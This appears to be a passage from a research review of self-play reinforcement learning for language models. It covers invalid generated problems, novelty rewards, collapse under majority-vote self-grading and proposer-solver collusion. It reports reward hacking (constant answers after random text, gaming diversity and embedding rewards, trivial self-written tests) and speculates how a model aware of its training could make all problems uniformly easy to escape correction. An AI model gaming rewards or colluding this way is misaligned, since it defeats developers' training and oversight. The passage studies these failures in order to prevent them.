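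To test whether invalid problems do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both versions contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in the original version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the second. The model scored 46.2 before training, 46.5 after training on the original set and 49.9 after training on the repaired one. The original set therefore led to almost no measurable improvement. Some of the gain from the repaired set may have come from other improvements that GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, made while repairing the problems.

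R-Quest first trains the solver to recognise invalid problems, using 1,943 examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled. The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection and loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid problem. During self-play, the solver examines each new problem nine times, and the proposer loses reward if more than half of the responses reject the problem.

R-Quest also replaces BLEU with a direct comparison. A frozen copy of the original model compares each problem with eight others chosen at random from the batch, and the proposer earns nothing if any of them is the same type of exercise. If a share p of the batch belongs to that type, the chance of passing is about

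(1 − p)⁸

which is 43 percent for a type that makes up a tenth of the batch and 6 percent for one that makes up three tenths. In the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24 percent of R-Quest's training problems, compared with 69 percent of R-Zero's.

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's score rose to 49.1 and then fell to 34.6, well below the untrained model's 46.2. R-Quest scored above 49.1 in every round and reached 51.9 in the last. R-Quest's scores collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but without the novelty check they declined more gently and stayed above the untrained model's.

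R-Quest has no memory of earlier rounds, yet its scores stayed steady. This suggests that a system can avoid R-Zero's decline without such a memory, and that invalid problems may have contributed more to that decline than repetition did. The causes are hard to separate, because the labels from the solver's votes also became much less accurate in R-Zero. R-Quest also had outside help, since a stronger model taught its solver to recognize invalid problems.

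### Novelty for the solver and coverage of topics

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty using the solver's internal activity. When the solver reads a problem, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and the system averages these into one list for the whole problem. A small detector learns from these averages to distinguish problems the solver has trained on from problems held back. The proposer earns extra reward for problems the detector rates as unfamiliar. This measure can in principle change as the solver learns, whereas BLEU gives the same result for the same two texts throughout training.

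Lee, Nam and colleagues report that the method lets models improve over many more rounds. Li, Huang and colleagues also rebuilt it, generating 20,000 candidate problems per round because the method requires twice the usual 10,000. The table gives the best average score on seven mathematics tests within five rounds.

| System | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 3 billion weights, based on Llama |
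|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

OCNR made almost no difference to the best score, though here too the comparison leaves out what happened after the peak.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) instead measures how much of mathematics the problems cover. Mishra embedded about 12,500 human-written competition problems and grouped them into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics. The untrained model's problems fell into 89 of these, while R-Zero's fell into only 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's problems, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them involved finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

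Mishra's system, Prism, keeps a running count of the problems in each cluster and carries it from round to round. The proposer's reward is

difficulty reward × (1 + 5 × e^(−n ÷ n̄))

where n is the count for the problem's cluster and n̄ is the average count. A problem in an empty cluster earns six times its difficulty reward, and one in an average cluster earns about 2.8 times. In a very crowded cluster, the bonus almost disappears. Each round also starts with a new proposer copied from the latest solver.

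Prism's problems covered 107 clusters, but Mishra notes that the same embedding model both set the reward and measured the coverage, so an independent measure would be more convincing. The solver also improved only slightly. On a test of 500 problems, its accuracy was 79.6 percent with R-Zero and 81.0 percent with Prism, a difference of about seven problems. A score near 80 percent on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run under the same conditions, but five of its seven scores match those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, so they may be published figures.

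Training a proposer does not always narrow its output. Chen and colleagues compared problems a proposer wrote one at a time during training with 6,400 problems the model had written before training, 16 per request. The problems written during training were more varied. However, writing 16 at once may encourage repetition, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### Does the model itself become less varied?

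Repetitive problems could be a symptom of a wider loss of variety. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, in Absolute Zero. Entropy fell during training in models with three billion and seven billion weights, as it does in ordinary RLVR. In both models, the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's.

Entropy stayed higher in a version of the smaller model whose proposer received no updates. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles puts twice the pressure on the shared weights. If so, the lower entropy with both roles trained may result from the number of updates rather than anything particular to writing problems. Giving the solver twice as many updates while keeping the proposer frozen would help separate the two explanations.

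Like BLEU, entropy can fail to detect repeated problems because it measures variety in the tokens. A proposer that picks at random between rabbits and cars has high entropy at that word, even if every story leads to the same equations. *Dr. Zero* interprets fluctuating proposer entropy as continued exploration of new kinds of question, but it could come from wording alone. In R-Diverse, the proposer's entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.94 while the share of duplicates fell, which is better evidence because the two measures agree.

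Rising rewards are also an unreliable sign of useful variety. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure a dataset contains. From the first round to the second, the proposer's average reward on induction tasks rose from −0.78 to −0.48, but epiplexity rose by only about 1 percent.

### Did the solver learn anything new?

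A model can score higher either by solving new problems or by solving familiar ones more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Its average pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@20 is about 0.99. After training, it solves one problem 80 percent of the time and the other never. Pass@1 has doubled to 0.4, but pass@20 has fallen to 0.5 because the model can no longer solve the other problem.

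Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's trained models with the original models on two coding tests and on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The trained models did better at small k. The originals did better at large k, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results show neither new abilities nor a clear loss of old ones. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of problems may preserve more of the original model's range than ordinary RLVR does.

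They also offer a proof that self-play cannot take a model beyond its original abilities. It treats each update as a reweighting of answers the model already produces, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But language models normally give almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so this rules out very little. In a second version, one update can raise the total probability of very unlikely answers by at most a fixed factor, but even a small factor can compound into a large increase over hundreds of updates. The proof also doesn't account for how training on one problem changes weights the model uses for others. The pass@k results are stronger evidence, though they cover only one system and two fairly small models.

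### Can a model game a novelty reward?

The clearest cases of gaming come from rewards for varied answers rather than varied problems. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a model on school mathematics with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. The researchers then counted diversity only to the extent that the response's embedding resembled the question's, but the model switched to random text superficially related to the question. R-Diverse and Prism also depend on embeddings, so a proposer might exploit them in similar ways.

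Rewarding novelty only when the work is sound closes some of these loopholes. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made responses much longer and less accurate. A length penalty kept them shorter, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses avoided both problems. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) applies the same principle to a proposer, which gets no reward unless both the solve rate and the diversity score are high enough.

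This protection depends on how well the system recognises sound problems. R-Diverse's coding model has instructions to code the most likely meaning of a flawed problem rather than report the flaw. One published sample problem is to count the ways to give 20 houses a "unique" colour each from a palette of 10, with no two neighbours alike. This is impossible if read literally, but Li, He and colleagues class it as an ordinary colouring problem in a new story. A proposer could also add a pointless step to a familiar problem, which would change the code without teaching anything new.

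R-Quest's validity check makes the opposite mistake of rejecting valid problems. After ten rounds, its solver rejected about 40 percent of the valid problems in a held-out test, along with 86 percent of the invalid ones. Majority voting over nine responses may reduce such errors during training, but a proposer rewarded through this check could still learn to avoid unusual problems that are valid. GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5 percent of R-Quest's problems valid from the fourth round on, but it had also labelled the check's training examples, so the two may make the same mistakes.

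Stronger pressure for novelty can also hurt the solver even when the proposer isn't gaming the novelty measure. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each problem with 16 others instead of eight, repetition fell further, but the solver scored lower throughout. They suspect that the stricter check removed harder variants of familiar exercises. Raising the weight on Prism's bonus from 5 to 8 lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 78.8 percent, which Mishra attributes to the proposer favoring obscure topics over good problems.

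## What happens when the model grades its own answers?

Besides invalid and repetitive problems, less accurate labels also contributed to R-Zero's decline. The labels are the solver's own votes. When Huang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's answers, 79 percent matched in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The Challenger was writing harder problems, on which the solver's votes were less reliable.

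### How a wrong answer earns the reward

Self-consistency rewards based on voting come in two common forms. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one and 0 to the rest. An agreement-share reward scores each answer by the fraction of answers in the group that match it.

Suppose a solver attempts a question 16 times and the correct answer is 12. Nine attempts give 15, five give 12, one gives 10 and one gives 20. The table shows each attempt's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

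| Answer | Attempts | Majority vote | Agreement share | Check against the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 9 | 1 (+0.88) | 0.56 (+0.80) | 0 (−0.67) |
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0 (−1.13) | 0.31 (−0.62) | 1 (+1.48) |
| 10 or 20 (wrong) | 1 each | 0 (−1.13) | 0.06 (−2.04) | 0 (−0.67) |

Both self-consistency rewards make 15 more probable and 12 less probable, while a check against the true answer does the opposite. If training continues until all 16 attempts give 15, each earns the maximum reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and this question no longer changes the weights. Switching to a check against the true answer at that point would not help, because all 16 attempts would earn 0 and every advantage would still be zero.

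*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that weak majorities have an outsized effect. If a share f of the attempts gives the most frequent answer, each of those attempts has an advantage of √((1 − f) ÷ f). This is 0.88 when nine of 16 attempts agree and 2.08 when three do. Votes scatter most on hard questions, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

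### How one answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how far one round of training can move the majority answer. If p is its current probability, the best possible policy under the majority-vote reward raises it to

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If each round doubled the odds, an answer with nine votes out of 16 would go from 56 percent to 72, 84 and then 91 percent. A real update covers only part of this distance, but it moves in the same direction.

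He and colleagues prove that if the model's most probable answer never changes during training and every update raises its probability, the model ends up always giving that answer. It keeps the lines of reasoning that already produced the answer, in their original proportions. The training therefore sharpens the model's existing preferences without adding anything new.

When two answers start out close together, the leader can change. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the chance that the runner-up wins. In the simplest case, where training adjusts each answer separately, it is

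P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap ÷ (σ√η))

Here Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the size of the training step, and σ measures the sampling noise. In one simulated example where the top two answers started close together, the runner-up won 30 percent of the time. Larger steps make this more likely, because a few lucky samples then count for more. In a real network the answers share weights, so updates to less popular answers can also change which answer wins.

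Hwang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with three models. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 percent. Training continued on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

Even so, training on majority votes often works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with seven billion weights on the majority answer from its own 32 attempts at each problem. They tried three collections of human-written problems and tested the model on competition problems outside these collections. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with every collection, and with two of them the peak matched that of training on the true answers.

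The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers. It then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept rising. Accuracy collapsed similarly on one of the other collections after more than two passes through the data.

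The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that gives one answer to everything makes every vote unanimous, so it earns the maximum reward without doing any mathematics. Judged by the reward alone, this reward hacking would have looked like successful training.

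Three changes helped. The first was stopping training early. A small set of problems with true answers, 1 percent of the collection, was enough to show when to stop, because accuracy on all the tests peaked at nearly the same step. The second was training on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse even when the researchers selected those problems by how strongly the votes agreed. The third was taking votes once, from the original model, and keeping those labels fixed. This made training stable, and the results were comparable to those from fresh votes. Fixed labels are harder to use in self-play because the proposer keeps writing problems that need new labels.

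### Why wrong labels do little harm at first

The early gains are puzzling if a vote can only reinforce what the model already prefers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains them by looking at whole batches of questions. The model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question also changes its output on others. In a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels on different questions mostly push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out, while correct labels tend to push them in a common direction and add up.

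Wilson and colleagues tested five models and found that, after correcting for sampling noise, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from the whole batch still raised the expected share of correct answers on 82 percent of those questions.

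The errors don't cancel out when they have something in common. To show this, the researchers took true labels and corrupted some of the rewards. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

| Share of rewards corrupted | At random | By a rule based on the response's length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
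| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 come from the correction for noise.) With the length rule, corrupting under a third of the rewards was enough to turn training away from the correct direction. Giving every question the same final answer is also an error shared across questions, so it would not cancel out. A proposer that keeps writing the same few types of problem may increase the risk, because a solver that misunderstands one type will mislabel many problems in the same way.

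Even without a collapse, training on true answers eventually gave better results than training on votes. On a 500-problem test, the model's most frequent answer was correct on 74.7 percent of problems before training, 77.2 percent after 20 steps on votes, and 84.5 percent after 20 steps on true answers. The voting errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than independent errors would have. These runs were far too short to reach the stage at which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

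### When confidence tracks correctness

He et al. argue that the outcome depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy before training. Sharpening, which rewards the model for responses it already considers probable, helps if the answers it prefers are mostly right and entrenches errors if they are mostly wrong. To observe this, they sharpened a model with 1.7 billion weights separately on each of 25 problems. On 22, the model only became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

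On the full DAPO collection, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but performance then declined. He et al. tried five self-generated rewards and varied four training settings. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Models that take longer to collapse when trained on their own votes also seem to benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning. He et al. trained seven models on their own votes and counted each as collapsed when fewer than 1 percent of its rewards were accurate. The first model collapsed after 34 steps and the last after 383. When they trained the same models on true answers, the first to collapse gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and the last gained 17.1. Size also mattered in R-Zero, where a model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after 15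 steps of solver training and one with four billion peaked after 45.

Training on a small set of problems can prevent the general collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. He and colleagues suggest that the model can make its answers to a few problems agree by memorising them, without changing how it responds to everything else. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong even improved the model's score on AIME 2024.

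Training on a small set of questions can still make the model worse at those questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on the AIME 2025 problems, where almost all of its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among the model's answers rose towards 100 percent, and validation accuracy fell to zero.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem while three models trained on the test problems themselves. The models got worse at 21.6 percent of the problems they could initially solve, and only 0.7 percent of problems went from unsolved to solved. A Llama model with three billion weights got worse at 53.8 percent of the problems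 in one test, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent because larger gains on other problems outweighed the losses. For the strongest of the three models, the share that got worse was 0.8 percent. Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. The leading answers changed often early in training and then settled, and test accuracy fell only after that.

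Voting is difficult in programming because two correct programs can look quite different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four rewards for confidence instead of agreement in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* The best reward briefly reached 16.6 percent on a coding test, above the 15.4 percent reached at step 100 by training on real test cases. But under all four rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer by step 100, because the model could be more confident in short answers. With real test cases, responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens.

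Self-grading works better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. He et al. had models judge their own Countdown solutions. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the solver was exploiting the judge's mistakes, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. Self-judging worked much better than rewarding confidence.

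### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Most of these experiments used fixed sets of questions. In self-play, the proposer can also change the questions in ways that make false agreement easier. *Survive or Collapse* tested whether stability depends more on the rewards or on the data gate that filters proposed problems.

The researchers trained one model with four billion weights as both proposer and solver, using GRPO on two tasks. In the first, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The second uses a tiny language with 15 operations and two whole-number variables, in which every valid expression produces exactly one whole number. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), MUL(y, 2)) gives 8 when x = 1 and y = 4. The model had never seen this language in its original training, so habits learned from existing code could not explain the results.

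The solver attempts each problem 16 times. Its reward is either grounded in the executed output or a self-consistency reward equal to the agreement share. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. In the grounded version, the training program measures s against the executed output. In the other version, it uses the output that the proposer itself stated. (By this formula, a proposer that states a false output can earn more, because the solver is less likely to match it.)

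With the gate on, a Python task enters training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice, much as in Absolute Zero. The gate for the tiny language rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero. With the gate off, anything in a readable format enters training. The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations on each task.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
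|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own stated output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own stated output | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own stated output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

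In Python, the gate made far more difference than the rewards. Replacing the solver's grounded reward with self-consistency lowered the score by only 0.04 when the gate was in place, but without the gate, scores for all four reward combinations fell almost to zero. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, input prediction and code writing.

The results in the tiny language are less clear. Each score there comes from 150 problems, so chance alone gives it a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be due to chance, but the gains from 0.53 to about 0.61 are not much larger than chance could produce.

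### Two routes to collapse

Solvers with a self-consistency reward collapsed through false consensus. The researchers tracked it with the gap between reward and true accuracy:

gap = average self-consistency reward − share of answers that execution confirms

In the example with 16 answers, the average agreement-share reward is 0.42 and the true accuracy is 0.31, so the gap between them is 0.11. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, the gap is 1. In Python without the gate, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps. With the gate and a proposer that used its own stated outputs, it stayed near zero.

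A solver with a grounded reward gains nothing from false consensus, but in Python it collapsed too. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output was ambiguous. For instance, a program that turns a set of words into a list can return them in a different order on each run, so the solver may predict a possible output and still receive no reward. As such programs filled the training pool, the reward became less informative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is less clear why its accuracy fell from 14 percent to under 1 percent.

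In the tiny language, solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate. The researchers attribute this to the interpreter, which can't produce ambiguous outputs. Invalid expressions are probably also harmless to these solvers, because every attempt at an expression with no value should earn 0 and so produce no update. A solver rewarded for agreement can still earn the full reward on such an expression.

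The paper concludes that no reward it tested is enough without the gate. That is true of the Python experiments, but in the tiny language a grounded solver reward prevented collapse, though it did not produce clear learning.

### A better-informed proposer made things worse

Without the gate, a Python solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used the outputs the proposer stated. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes clearer programs, on which the solver more easily gives consistent answers.

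This explanation does not fit well with the other results. The gate admits only programs that run reliably, and the same pair of rewards was stable with the gate on. The paper argues elsewhere that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. In the tiny language, final accuracy was higher with the grounded proposer, at 0.38 against 0.18. The faster collapse may therefore be specific to Python or to a particular run.

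### Letting some invalid tasks through

The researchers then opened the gate gradually. Valid tasks always entered training, and invalid ones entered with a probability called the leak rate. Both roles used the versions of their rewards that do not depend on execution.

| Leak rate | Accuracy at predicting Python outputs | Average over a mixed set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| 5% | 0.668 | – |
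| 20% | 0.651 | above its starting value |
| 40% | 0.004 | 0.329 (started at 0.313) |
| 70% | – | 0.305 (started at 0.316) |

Accuracy on the task the model was practising fell from 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 percent to 0.004 at 40 percent. At 40 percent, the mixed average was still slightly above its starting value because it included easier and less closely related problems. A developer who compared it only with the starting value might have concluded that training was safe. Comparing it with the strict gate's 0.619 would have exposed the problem.

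The gap between reward and true accuracy was a much earlier warning sign, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak rate of only 5 percent. But measuring it requires the true outputs, which a system without an outside check lacks.

The share of invalid tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and how many of the proposer's tasks are invalid. If half are invalid, a 20 percent leak rate makes 17 percent of the admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten are invalid, the same leak rate makes 64 percent of the admitted tasks invalid. A proposer that drifts towards invalid tasks can therefore greatly increase their share in training, even if the leak rate stays the same.

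Loosening the gate later in training did not help. The researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then raised the leak rate to 5 percent. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the strict gate. A 5 percent leak from the beginning had left accuracy at 0.668. There is no obvious reason why a later leak should do more harm, so chance differences between runs may be large.

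The strict gate gave the best results but did not keep the model improving indefinitely. Late in training, under 1 percent of the proposer's output entered the pool. Even in the run with both rewards grounded, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly by practising stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Admitting invalid tasks did not extend progress. The researchers suggest occasionally bringing in outside problems.

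### How much the gate depends on execution

All of these runs used a single four-billion-weight model and short programs, so the safe leak rate could be quite different for a larger model or another subject. Saying that the self-consistency runs had no access to ground truth is also only partly accurate. Their rewards did not use it, but the Python gate ran every program twice and rejected those without a stable output. This ensured that each remaining program had a right answer, although the gate did not check the solver's answer against it.

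R-Zero's gate lacks that outside information. It relies on the solver's own votes, and it did not prevent the decline. For mathematics written in ordinary language, no interpreter can confirm that a problem has exactly one answer. R-Quest's learned check for invalid questions is the nearest substitute, but it too used outside information, because a stronger model labelled its training examples.

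## Can proposer and solver collude?

Collusion means two roles coordinate to raise their rewards in a way that defeats a check one role should place on the other. In R-Zero, the solver's votes decide which of the proposer's problems enter training. Whenever one role's output affects the other's reward, the two could in principle help each other earn more without the model getting better at reasoning. Several papers on proposer-solver training warn of collusion or take precautions against it, but the measurements come from a different kind of game.

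### Agreement, convention or shared optimum

A solver may correctly answer almost all of its proposer's problems even though they look hard. One possible explanation is a deliberate agreement, in which each role does its part because it expects the other to do the same. Another is a learned convention. If the proposer happened to use a certain variable name whenever the answer was even, and the solver happened to learn the pattern, training could strengthen both habits as long as they led to reward for both roles. Neither role would need to represent an arrangement. A third possibility is a shared optimum, in which the problems are easier than they look and each role separately gets enough reward from them. This is not collusion, because neither role relies on the other's cooperation.

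| Explanation | If an equally able solver from another training run takes over | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate agreement | The success stops until the newcomer joins in | Messages or reasoning mention the arrangement, and removing them changes the behaviour |
| Learned convention | The solve rate drops | Rewording the problems without changing their meaning also lowers the solve rate |
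| Shared optimum | Nothing changes | The behaviour disappears after further training with a different reward |

These tests can mislead when the replacement solver is too similar to the original. Two copies of one model may share a convention from their original training or develop the same one independently, so a solver from a different model family makes a better test. False consensus, where a solver's own answers agree but are wrong, is a separate failure because it involves only the solver.

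### What the two roles earn together

The argument for expecting collusion begins with the total reward. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns 1 − s for a problem with solve rate s, or nothing if every attempt fails. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, use the same amounts. The following calculation comes from neither paper. The solver's average reward is

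s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−0.5) = 1.5s − 0.5

For any problem that the solver gets right at least once, the two roles together therefore earn

(1 − s) + (1.5s − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5s

| Correct attempts, out of 8 | Proposer | Solver's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined reward of the proposer and solver is highest for trivial problems, even though the proposer gets no reward for them. If both roles were trained only to maximize their combined reward, the proposer would fill training with problems that the solver always gets right.

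This result depends on the exact rewards. The preference for easy problems comes entirely from the half point the solver loses for a wrong answer. If wrong answers earned 0, the total would be 1 for every solvable problem. With R-Zero's rewards, the total is 3s up to s = ½ and 2 − s above it, so it peaks at s = ½, the intermediate difficulty the designers wanted.

### Why shared weights do not maximise the total

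Using one model as both proposer and solver may not be enough to make it maximise their combined reward. Zhao and colleagues do write Absolute Zero's objective as a sum of the two rewards, with an adjustable weight on the solver's. By the calculation above, easy problems would maximise that sum whenever the weight exceeded two thirds.

The training procedure averages each role's rewards separately. In a batch with two proposed problems whose solve rates are 0.25 and 0.875, the proposer earns 0.75 and 0.125. The harder problem therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the easier one −1, so the update makes problems like the harder one more probable. If the proposer received the total instead, the two problems would earn 0.625 and 0.9375, and the signs of the advantages would reverse.

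The solver gets no credit for which problem it receives. When it answers an easy problem correctly, the update makes that answer more probable given the problem, but does not reward the text of the problem, which the same model wrote as proposer. Updates for one role still change the other's behaviour, but training does not select for changes that raise the two roles' combined reward. *Survive or Collapse* describes the two objectives as linked only through the pool of training problems and the proposer's reward, which depends on the solver.

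A single-model baseline in *PopuLoRA* settled on easy problems. This may not have been collusion, because the proposer loses a full point for an invalid problem and could have learned to avoid that penalty by keeping problems easy.

Some designs pass credit between the roles. They can give both roles a common reward, such as the quality rating that Kuba and colleagues added. In their system, the competing parts of the two rewards cancel when added together, leaving twice the average rating. The proposer then gains when the solver writes an answer that the rating model scores highly. A designer could also score a whole exchange with one number and apply it to everything both roles wrote. Credit can also pass between the roles without any change to the weights if they interact repeatedly and retain a record of the previous outcome.

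A model that understood its training could also try to maximise the total on purpose. If it made only a few of its problems easy, those would earn less reward than the rest of the batch, and training would discourage them. But if it made every problem equally easy, the proposer's rewards would all be the same, so every advantage would be zero and training would not correct the behaviour.

Even without a shared reward, the proposer and solver also both gain from hints on problems that are too hard. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the proposer earns 0 and the solver averages −0.5. A hint that leads to a single success raises the proposer's reward to 0.875 and the solver's average to −0.31. The short description the proposer writes for Absolute Zero's induction tasks could carry such hints, because Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on its content. Some description is necessary,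 since countless programs fit the same few examples. The reward gives the proposer no incentive to reveal much, because it falls as the solve rate rises further.

### Warnings and precautions

The most direct claim of collusion concerns models that write both programs and the tests for them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model that can see its own program while writing tests will write trivial ones, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. Like the earlier total-reward argument, it depends on the sum of both roles' rewards. The program-writing role's reward is p, the share of tests passed. Before any record of past failures exists, half of the testing role's reward is for valid tests and half is for 1 − p, the share of tests failed. If all the tests are valid, the total is 1 + 0.5p, which is highest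 when every program passes. However, a testing role that receives only its own reward still gets less reward for writing weak tests.

Wang, Yan and colleagues did not measure self-collusion. To rule it out in their single-model comparison, they hid the program from the model when it wrote the tests. Their system uses two models with opposed rewards and lets the tester read the program. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, this system averaged 56.95 percent on three coding benchmarks, against 55.88 for the single model. Hiding the program from the separate tester lowered the score to 55.00, so the advantage seems to come from the tester's access to the program. When the researchers rewarded the separate tester only for validity, it too ended up writing trivial tests, so the tester's own reward can produce trivial tests without collusion.

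*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately combines competition with cooperation. One model plays both roles, using a search engine in each. The proposer receives an answer from existing question sets, searches for related facts, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then searches for the answer. If s is the solver's success rate, the solver earns 1 for each correct answer and the proposer earns 1 − s, even when s = 0. The solver's average reward and the proposer's reward therefore always sum to 1, so the roles cannot raise the total by working together.

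On its own, this reward would favour questions with no correct answer, so each question must first pass a check. The solver receives the documents that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and must answer correctly without searching. Lu and colleagues formulated this as a goal for both roles to maximise together, but found that training on both goals at once was inefficient, so they used the check as a filter that discards failed questions. This also closed a possible route to collusion, because the solver earns nothing for letting a question through.

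The filter rejects any question that contains its own answer. A proposer would gain little from such a leak, since the solver would find the answer at once and the proposer's reward would fall. Lu and colleagues describe an exploit that works against the solver instead. A proposer that has read five biographies can ask who was born earliest. The question passes because the solver can answer it from the five documents, but in an open search nobody could tell which five people are meant. The unrelated documents make such questions more likely to fail the check.

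| Version of the check | Average on three simpler tests | Average on four tests that need several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without a check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain. Scores did not rise steadily as the number increased, and most tests had only 500 questions, so chance could explain some of the differences.

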